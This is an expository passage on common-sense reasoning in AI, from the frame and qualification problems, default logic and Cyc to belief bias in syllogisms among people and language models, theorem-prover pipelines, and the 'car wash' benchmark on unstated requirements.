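A rule to correct the cholera mistake, such as "if the patient has cholera, give plenty of fluid to drink", would need exceptions. An unconscious patient cannot drink and needs a drip instead, and that exception needs another for a clinic that has run out of sterile fluid. Almost any useful everyday rule has more exceptions than anyone can list, which McCarthy called the *qualification problem*.

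He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the man proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. His suggestions and objections are logically correct, since the wording does not exclude any of these things, but a sensible person would know to ignore such possibilities.

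The second difficulty is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. A program that plans ahead has to represent what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Moving a blue block doesn't change its colour, but a program can't deduce that from the statement that the block has moved. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that a blue block is still blue after someone moves it, and another for when someone picks it up. With 100 kinds of action and 500 properties, there could be 50,000 such statements, nearly all about properties that the action doesn't change. A general rule that blue things stay blue would be false, because a blue thing can be painted another colour.

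Programmers can write all the axioms when the world is small enough, as they did for Shakey, an early robot that worked in a very simple environment. Another approach is to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions, but this misses side effects. For example, a description of someone walking into a room may not mention that their shirt moves with them.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett showed how these difficulties lead to a third, deciding what is relevant. In his story, a robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

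The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as the robot starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of ones to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

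R1D1's deductions were all correct, and it would eventually have reached the one about the bomb. It needed a way to reach that deduction without first working through all the others. Marvin Minsky argued, in a passage Dennett quotes, that adding axioms about relevance would not help, because a logical system would still derive the unwanted conclusions and would also derive statements that they were irrelevant.

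McCarthy meant something narrower by the frame problem. In his comments on Dennett's paper (1985), he said that Dennett used the term for the more general problem of expressing the consequences of actions. Later philosophers broadened the term further. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem as explaining how a system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) objects that such broad readings stray from the logical problem AI researchers discovered, which has solutions. The objection to the terminology is fair, but solving the narrow problem does not give a robot a way to find the relevant fact.

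People are not perfect planners either. Dennett points out that intelligent people can plan how to move a piano and then run into an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that they avoid worse trouble by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and by checking their progress often. If he is right, people cope partly by noticing problems early, without working out every consequence beforehand.

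### Taking a conclusion back

Everyday reasoning also differs from deduction in that new information can overturn a valid conclusion. Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that if a set of premises implies a conclusion, adding more premises doesn't change that. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy gives the example of someone who learns that McCarthy has a car and concludes that it would be a good idea to ask him for a lift. The person drops the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired and returns to it on hearing that the car will be ready in half an hour, although none of the new facts contradicts an earlier one.

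Birds are the standard example. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and penguins do not fly, the argument is still valid but the statements are now inconsistent. Changing the first premise to "all birds fly except penguins" still leaves out ostriches and birds with clipped wings. A premise that listed every exception would be useless, because nobody could conclude that a sparrow flies without first checking the whole list.

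Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, has rules such as "if $x$ is a bird, and nothing implies that $x$ does not fly, conclude that $x$ flies." The program applies this rule to Tweety until it receives the information about penguins. The programmer can add ostriches later without rewriting the rule. McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes there are no more exceptions than the known facts require.

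McCarthy thought that people rely on similar defaults when they communicate. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, a judge will side with the customer, who didn't need to mention that birds fly. If the builder does put a top on and the customer refuses to pay in full because his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, since the customer should have said that the bird was a penguin.

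Defaults also seemed to solve the frame problem neatly, by assuming that everything stays as it was unless something changes it. In the mid-1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple case where this fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a turkey named Fred. The natural conclusion is that Fred dies, but default logic also permits a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Default logic gives no reason to prefer the first story, because it breaks the default that Fred stays alive, just as the second breaks the default that the gun stays loaded.

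Later theories handle the turkey example by favouring stories in which the fewest changes happen without a cause. Shooting causes Fred's death, whereas nothing causes the gun to unload. This is an advance, though researchers needed years to reach a conclusion that people find obvious. According to the encyclopedia, many researchers had hoped that non-monotonic logic would become a general method for reasoning under uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s probabilities worked better in many applications.

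### Writing common sense down

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought that what AI systems mainly lacked was knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down what people take for granted. Lenat (1995) gives examples, such as that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Writers hardly ever state such things in books because they assume that readers know them.

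The project's writers found these facts by looking at what ordinary sentences left out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. A writer on the project would generalize this fact as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads", and enter it in a formal language as true by default.

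Lenat and Marcus also show how Cyc could reason from such facts. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the person is smiling. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines rules such as "people love their children", "a first step is a significant accomplishment" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" until it finds one. Every step is valid, but each rule is only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. If six rules each held 95% of the time, independently, all six would hold about 74% of the time.

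Searching so much knowledge was slow. Cyc's developers eventually wrote more than 1,100 reasoning programs, each for a particular kind of problem, and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reported that the theorem prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team turned it off around 2013. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Like R1D1, the theorem prover could in principle have found the answers, but not soon enough to be useful.

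Cyc lasted far longer than its leaders had expected. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might conclude within five years. Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted by Tsai (2025), estimates that it eventually took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and produced about 30 million assertions. Lenat had predicted that with enough knowledge Cyc would begin to learn by reading and run scientific experiments on its own. Liu concludes that this never happened, and that all known commercial uses of Cyc relied on standard methods.

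Lenat and Marcus are more favourable, writing that Cyc could answer trillions of common-sense questions almost instantly, including how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. But Lenat ran the company that owned Cyc, and outsiders had little opportunity to check such claims. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also argues for reasoning from explicit common-sense knowledge, but suggests that this secrecy may be one reason why Cyc had little influence on AI research. Cyc's history is strong evidence that writing down common sense by hand takes a great deal of work, though it does not prove that it is impossible. Language models have since learned much of the same knowledge from text, although they can still miss an unstated fact.

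### What explicit rules are good for

Cyc was expensive because its knowledge had to be written out explicitly, but this also made its answers easy to examine. It could show every step behind an answer, with the source of each fact and rule. MYCIN's developers could also read its rules, find a mistaken one and change it without retraining anything. McCarthy could explain MYCIN's cholera advice by listing what its variables stood for.

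A simple program can also check a formal proof line by line. The check does not depend on how the proof was found, so a correct proof from an unreliable source is as good as any other. Researchers now use this by connecting language models to theorem provers. However, the check guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. A checker would have passed MYCIN's reasoning about tetracycline, because the need for fluids was missing from the premises.

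Explicit rules therefore work best where people can state nearly everything that matters in advance. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends MYCIN's method for problems with a limited vocabulary and a fixed list of possible answers. McCarthy also insisted that programs can do many useful things without common sense, and gave MYCIN and chess programs as examples.

Lenat and Marcus propose using logic and language models to check each other. A user should be suspicious when a language model makes a claim that no logical argument supports, or when a logical system reaches a conclusion that rarely appears in human writing. The second check might have caught the cholera advice, since almost anything written about treating cholera mentions replacing the lost fluid.

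## Syllogisms: judging validity when the conclusion sounds wrong

MYCIN applied its rules in the same way whatever they were about. If its developers had replaced "tuberculosis" with a nonsense word in every rule, the program would have made the same inferences. Ignoring the subject of an argument is harder for people, and for many language models, which learned from what people wrote.

Psychologists study this with syllogisms, the arguments that Aristotle analysed. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each typically relates two groups in one of four ways: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. Validity depends only on the syllogism's form, not on whether the facts make its conclusion believable, so a valid or invalid syllogism can have a believable or unbelievable conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language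 Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives an everyday example of each of these four combinations.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers, and robins are birds, so robins have feathers. | All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. |

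The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone judging validity alone must judge them the same way. Most people can easily see that the argument about mice is invalid. The one about roses is also invalid, but this is easier to miss because roses really are flowers. *Belief bias*, also called a content effect, is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable.

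### What people accept

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested students at Plymouth Polytechnic in three experiments. In the first, 24 students each read four short passages written like current affairs articles, with the premises of a syllogism hidden in each. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed.

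One of the valid arguments was that no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, and therefore some cigarettes are not addictive. If the conclusion is reversed to "some addictive things are not cigarettes", it becomes believable but no longer follows. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap ones contained no nicotine, both premises would be true, but the new conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

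| Share of answers accepting the conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted a believable conclusion equally often whether or not it followed. Validity affected their answers only when they disbelieved the conclusion. In the second, a group that saw only the premises had the same bias, so the passages had not caused it. The bias remained in the third, even though the instructions emphasised twice that students should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, later found that 157 people were slower and less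 accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

Evans and colleagues suggest that people may uncritically accept conclusions they agree with, and check the logic only when they disagree. They also suggest that people may misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means, and feel free to accept any believable conclusion that the premises do not contradict. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right.

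The students also didn't divide neatly into logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and getting one right barely predicted getting the other right. Of the 16 students who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that argument, 8 accepted the other.

Outside a laboratory, belief bias is often sensible. If the conclusion of a valid argument is that whales walk, at least one premise must be false, and a person who refuses to believe the conclusion is right. Harman's distinction between implication and reasoning applies here, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether to believe it are different questions. The students' mistake was to let their answer to the second affect their answer to the first. Accepting the argument about roses is harder to defend. Its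 conclusion is true, but a person who accepts the argument wrongly believes that the premises prove it.

### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test in which content matters in a different way. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The person taking the test must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

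The answer is D and 7. The rule is false if the D has anything but a 3 on its back, or if the 7 has a D on its back. Most people correctly choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Turning over the 3 is useless, because the rule allows any letter on its other side. People who choose it seem to confuse "if D, then 3" with "if 3, then D".

The problem becomes much easier when the cards stand for people in a bar. Each card has a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. When the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logical structure is the same, but it is easier to see that a 25-year-old's drink doesn't matter.

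Training in logic or mathematics does not fully solve the problem. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which fewer than half of academic mathematicians solved an abstract version of the Wason selection task. In the 2022 paper's own experiment, participants had to choose exactly two cards, and overall they did not do significantly better than the one-in-six success rate expected from random picks. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones.

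### The same bias in language models

Lampinen and colleagues were among the first to show that language models have similar biases. Their study, published in a journal in 2024, tested models that are now old, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen the answers in training, and gave the same problems to people.

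Content made little difference on an easy task. Told "if puddles are bigger than seas", both people and models could usually work out that seas are smaller than puddles. With syllogisms, however, both were more accurate when the logic agreed with their beliefs, and both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its form. People and models also tended to get the same syllogisms wrong, and models were less confident about problems that people took longer to answer.

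On the four-card task, most of the models did better than the people, though they too did better with realistic rules. People often made the mistake of choosing the two cards the rule mentions, such as D and 3. Models did this less often but were more likely than people to choose a card like F, which can't break the rule. Two systems can therefore have the same bias without reasoning in the same way.

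### A content effect worked through

To measure belief bias more exactly, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built a set of 1,280 syllogisms. They started with the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 of which lead to a valid conclusion. They filled in each pair with ten sets of related words, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one. They then asked ten models, including Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge whether some of these syllogisms were valid.

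| Kind of argument | Correct without a chain of thought | Correct with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.00% | 98.67% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.04% | 100.00% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.50% | 86.64% |

The content effect is the average advantage that a model gets when plausibility points to the right answer. If $A$ stands for accuracy, it is

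$$CE = \frac{(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})}{2}$$

A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it determines every answer. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B was 39.08 percentage points more accurate on valid arguments when the conclusion was plausible, and 30.54 points more accurate on invalid arguments when the conclusion was implausible. These differences average 34.81 points, or 0.348. With a chain of thought, they shrank to 5.57 and 13.36 points, an average of about 9.5 points, or 0.095 (Bertolazzi and colleagues report 0.096).

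The same formula gives 0.65 for the Plymouth students in the first experiment, about 0.39 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The students were more biased than the model, though the comparison is rough because Evans and colleagues used only a few forms of syllogism. Their errors were also more lopsided. In the first experiment, the students accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while the model accepted about a third.

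A chain of thought does not always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote plausible-looking steps and still chose the answer that fitted their beliefs, despite instructions to ignore plausibility. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved examples before each question. Its content effect was 10.1 points when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 3.8 when they did not. Writing out the steps gives a model a chance to check the form of an argument, but the model can also use them to justify the answer it would have given anyway.

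### Overlapping directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers for every token. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model gave its verdict. They then subtracted the average for arguments the model called invalid from the average for arguments it called valid. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, from "invalid" towards "valid". In a separate task, the model judged whether statements such as "some dogs are cats" were true, which gave the researchers a second direction, from "false" towards "true".

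They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two main models. The directions for two other choices between two labels, including whether a request was harmful, had little similarity to the one for validity. This suggests that the first two directions are not similar simply because each represents a choice between two labels.

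The researchers then changed the numbers while a model was working. In some of the later layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction often reversed the model's judgement of whether an argument was valid. Doing the same with the validity direction likewise reversed judgements of whether a statement was true. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone, because it shows that changing one can affect the other.

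Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the directions were more similar. But the directions were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one, even though the content effect was much smaller with it, so their similarity cannot fully explain the effect. The researchers took measurements only at the moment before the verdict, so they could not see how the chain of thought reduced the effect.

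They also reduced the content effect directly. They subtracted the model's average state when judging truth from its average state when judging validity, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. It still got nearly one argument in five wrong, though plausibility now had little to do with which ones. Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a system logical, since random guessing would show no belief bias either.

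Nobody has shown why the two directions overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect the cause is the training text, in which valid arguments usually also have true premises. Arguments like the one about whales are rare there, so training does little to make a model separate validity from truth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the mistakes people make in writing, or may learn to rely on believability because most of the text they predict is believable. If the second explanation is right, people may have acquired the bias for a similar reason, since they mostly reason about familiar situations.

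### Can the best models recognise a plausible conclusion?

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made up of 40 originals and three variants of each. One variant replaced words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", another swapped the order of the premises, and the third did both. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when validity and believability agreed, minus its accuracy when they conflicted. The mean bias was 10.8 points. Four models (GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B) had a bias of less than 2 points, and all four judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly.

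The result for the four best models is convincing, because they made hardly any mistakes of either kind. The mean is less reliable. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply the following numbers of arguments:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A program that answered "incorrect" every time would be right about 64 of the 82 arguments where the labels agree and 20 of the 78 where they conflict, giving it an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with the largest reported bias (46.9 points), behaved similarly, accepting only 16% of valid arguments and about 2% of invalid ones. A model with those rates would show a bias of about 43 points even if believability had no influence on it. Two other models had negative scores, which a tendency to answer "correct"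 too readily could produce.

Poddar and colleagues' experiment does not support their further conclusion that the best models are excellent at logic but struggle to judge plausibility. The models were asked only whether each conclusion followed from the premises. The researchers then marked the same answers a second time for plausibility, treating an answer of "correct" as a judgement that the conclusion was believable. The two sets of labels agree on 82 of the 160 arguments, so a model with perfect logic would score 82/160, or 51%, on the second marking. The four best models scored between 51.6% and 52.2%.

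That score shows the models answered the question they were asked. Elsewhere in the paper, Poddar and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models judging validity independently of believability. The highest plausibility score was Llama 3.2 3B's 73.7%, but a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 76%. To find out whether a model can recognise a plausible statement, researchers have to ask it whether the statement is plausible, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did.

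These models are at least a generation behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Tests of a related weakness, confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), suggest that some newer models still show such effects. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that could search for information. It detected no confirmation bias in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but found an effect of 42 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions drawn from default rules, such as "birds fly". It found a strong bias in GPT-5.1 and almost none in the much smaller Qwen3-32B when that model reasoned at length first. Neither test used syllogisms, so a model that did badly on these tests could still judge validity perfectly.

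### Handing the argument to a theorem prover

Another way to avoid belief bias is to have a separate program, a theorem prover, judge the argument. It works only with symbols, so its result is the same whether the conclusion is about robins or blargs. But someone or something must first translate the English into symbols. In a 2026 task on syllogisms at SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, several teams used a language model for this step.

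Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a small version of Qwen3 to translate each sentence separately. One argument was that a computer is never a tablet and all tablets are electronic devices, so some electronic devices are not computers. A correct translation is

$$\forall x\,(\text{computer}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{tablet}(x))$$
$$\forall x\,(\text{tablet}(x) \rightarrow \text{device}(x))$$
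$$\exists x\,(\text{device}(x) \wedge \neg\text{computer}(x))$$

The first line means that no computer is a tablet, the second that every tablet is a device, and the third that at least one device is not a computer. A theorem prover called Prover9 then tries to derive the third line from the first two. It can do this as long as at least one tablet exists, because that tablet is a device and not a computer.

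This method was right on 95.8% of 500 practice arguments, compared with 84.2% when the same model judged the English directly. The content effect fell from 14.7 points to 2.3. When the researchers gave the formulas back to the model instead of to Prover9, accuracy dropped to 79.2%. This small model was therefore much better at translating arguments than at judging them.

A content effect as small as 2.3 may be nothing but chance. The competition's formula averages the sizes of the differences between groups of arguments, ignoring which way they point, so random errors always push it above zero. For a system with no bias, an accuracy of $a$ and $N$ arguments in each of the four groups, Kartáč and colleagues calculate that the expected value is about

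$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments per group, as in the competition's English test, chance alone would produce an average gap of 2.3 points between two groups. In the simulation, only four entries had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

Once an argument is translated correctly, checking its validity is easy. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help extract each argument's form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones, and got a perfect score on the English task. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also rewrites arguments in a standard form and applies fixed rules. But a separate program isn't essential. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arguments with abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.3% accuracy.

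These systems go wrong in the translation. In the argument about tablets, the model translated "not composed of computers" as a new property, "noncomputer". A person would see that a noncomputer is something that isn't a computer, but Prover9 treated the two words as unrelated, so it correctly found that the conclusion did not follow from what it had been given.

Akinfaderin and Diallo had more trouble with this step. Their system used a language model to identify the form of each argument, then passed the result to a solver called Z3. On its own, this method judged validity correctly only 74.7% of the time. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments but accepted only 52% of valid ones. A mistranslation nearly always makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid. In one case, the model read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of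 glass. In another, it treated "birds" and "class of birds" as two different groups.

Using Z3 only as a tiebreaker gave better results. Five combinations of models and prompts voted on each argument, and Z3's answer was used when the vote was three to two, which happened in 76 of 960 cases. Z3's answer differed from the majority's in 30 of those cases, and was right in 19 and wrong in 11. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. In all 11 wrong answers, Z3 classified a valid argument as invalid.

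Some sentences have no single correct translation. In one argument from the competition, the premises were "It is not true that any flower is a plant" and that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion was that some roses are not plants. The conclusion follows if the first premise means that no flower is a plant, but not if it means only that some flowers are not plants, because those flowers might all be tulips. Kartáč and colleagues traced nine of their system's 21 apparent errors in the practice arguments to ambiguities of this kind or to disagreements over what counts as a syllogism. Ten more were labelling mistakes by the people who prepared the data, and two were clear mistranslations.

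The validity of some syllogisms depends on how the judge interprets words like "all". In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not imply that some unicorns have horns. In Aristotle's logic it does, because he assumed that the groups being discussed have members. Akinfaderin and Diallo examined the competition's labels, concluded that the organisers followed Aristotle, and set Z3 to assume that the first group named in every "all" or "no" statement has at least one member.

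One of the 11 mistakes may come from that assumption. The argument was that anything that is a rose is a flower, that "under no circumstances is a flower a tree", and that some trees are therefore not roses. Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest that the unusual wording misled the translator. But even a perfect translation would have failed, because the groups named first in each premise are roses and flowers, so Z3 would not have assumed that any trees exist.

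## The car wash question: missing an unstated requirement

Unlike a syllogism, which states every premise needed to judge it, a practical question usually leaves out whatever the person asking takes for granted. On 15 February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted an example. He had asked four AI assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

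The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that some commenters connected the question with the frame problem, in the broad sense of working out which unstated facts matter.

The assistants made a mistake of judgement rather than deduction. Their advice to walk followed from a sound default rule that people should usually walk short distances, such as 50 metres. This case is an exception because the person needs to bring the car, but the question doesn't mention that need.

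### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Four days later, the company Opper AI published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 never chose it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 15 gave both answers; GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten. Over all 530 runs, the models chose driving 106 times, or 20%.

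Some models gave strange explanations for their answers. When Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving, it argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

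Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had a firm called Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. 71.5% chose driving. Seven models did better and 46 did worse. (Wunderlich writes that 48 did worse, which doesn't fit his own scores.) Some of the people who chose walking may have clicked without reading. But carelessness could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the participants clicked at random, so a fair number probably made the same mistake as the models.

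In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, suggests that the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. Opper's results only partly fit this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, also built to reason at length, was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time.

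### Is the question unclear?

One social media user quoted by IBM called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The question omits the car's location, and a car already at the car wash doesn't need to be driven there. Asking the question also suggests that walking is a real option, since someone who has to bring the car has nothing to decide. A cooperative listener might therefore look for a reading in which walking makes sense.

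If the missing information caused the mistake, supplying it should correct the mistake. Jo tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a distance of 100 metres. With no instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 runs. When Jo added a profile stating that the user was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs. Uncertainty about the car's location can explain some of the failures, but not most.

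The model's explanations don't suggest that it had found another reading either. Jo estimates that in about 70% of the wrong answers the model treated the question as one about distance, and that in about 10% it acknowledged that the car had to be there but recommended walking anyway. When Jo followed a wrong answer with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself 95% of the time in the runs without instructions. That question nearly states the missing requirement, so the corrections show only that the model could use the fact once someone had pointed to it.

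Still, the original wording is a poor basis for judging a model, and other questions of the same kind provide better evidence. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to check 141 everyday scenarios before testing any models. The car wash question appears to be among the scenarios that failed this check even after a rewrite, since one of them has the same identifier, A1-001. The list of rejected scenarios doesn't show which standard it failed to meet.

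Li and colleagues had earlier collected such questions in the Heuristic Override Benchmark, which they gave to 14 models. It includes 142 questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement. When something had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash question, the models were right 61.5% of the time on average. For other kinds of requirement, such as whether a person could carry a sofa on foot or whether a petrol station repaired tyres, the averages were between 82% and 93%. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy fell from 84% with a weak cue to 70% with a strong one.

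### How the distance changes the answer

To find out what drives the mistake, Li and colleagues varied the distance for seven models whose weights are public. They gave the models no chance to write an explanation. Instead, they added "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model favours walking. The distances ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, the researchers asked about going to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance.

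At 10 metres, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had a score of 6.1 for the coffee shop, meaning it favoured walking by about 450 to 1. For the car wash, the score was 2.4, or about 11 to 1. The need for the car made a large difference, but the model still favoured leaving it behind. For four of the models, the table gives the shortest tested distance at which each favoured driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
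|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

Qwen3-32B favoured walking to a car wash 1 kilometre away but driving to one 2 kilometres away, although the car is equally necessary in both cases. In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, but from a lower starting point, so the need for the car shifted the models' preference without determining it.

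GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak preference for walking in general, since even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1. Their main evidence is that its car wash score also fell with distance. That alone isn't convincing, because someone who understood that the car had to be there could still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres. But other results support their interpretation. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote out its reasoning in Opper's test, it chose driving only once in ten runs. On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, it got 31.7% of the questions about presence right, the second-lowest score of the 14 models.

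Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre shop example is questionable because they count driving there with a flat tyre as the right answer, but elsewhere they list driving on a flat tyre as an example of ignoring a requirement.

### When the requirement is gone

A model that recommended driving everywhere would always get the car wash question right. One could detect this by asking the model whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. This errand doesn't need the car, so a model that had accounted for the requirement in the first question should now recommend walking.

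Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 on this principle. Each of its 100 scenarios has two nearly identical versions, only one of which has an unstated requirement. In one scenario, the only difference is that "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. The model chooses between the action that meets the requirement, such as driving, and an easier one, such as walking.

*Selectivity* measures how much the model's choice depends on the requirement:

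$$S = p_A - p_R$$

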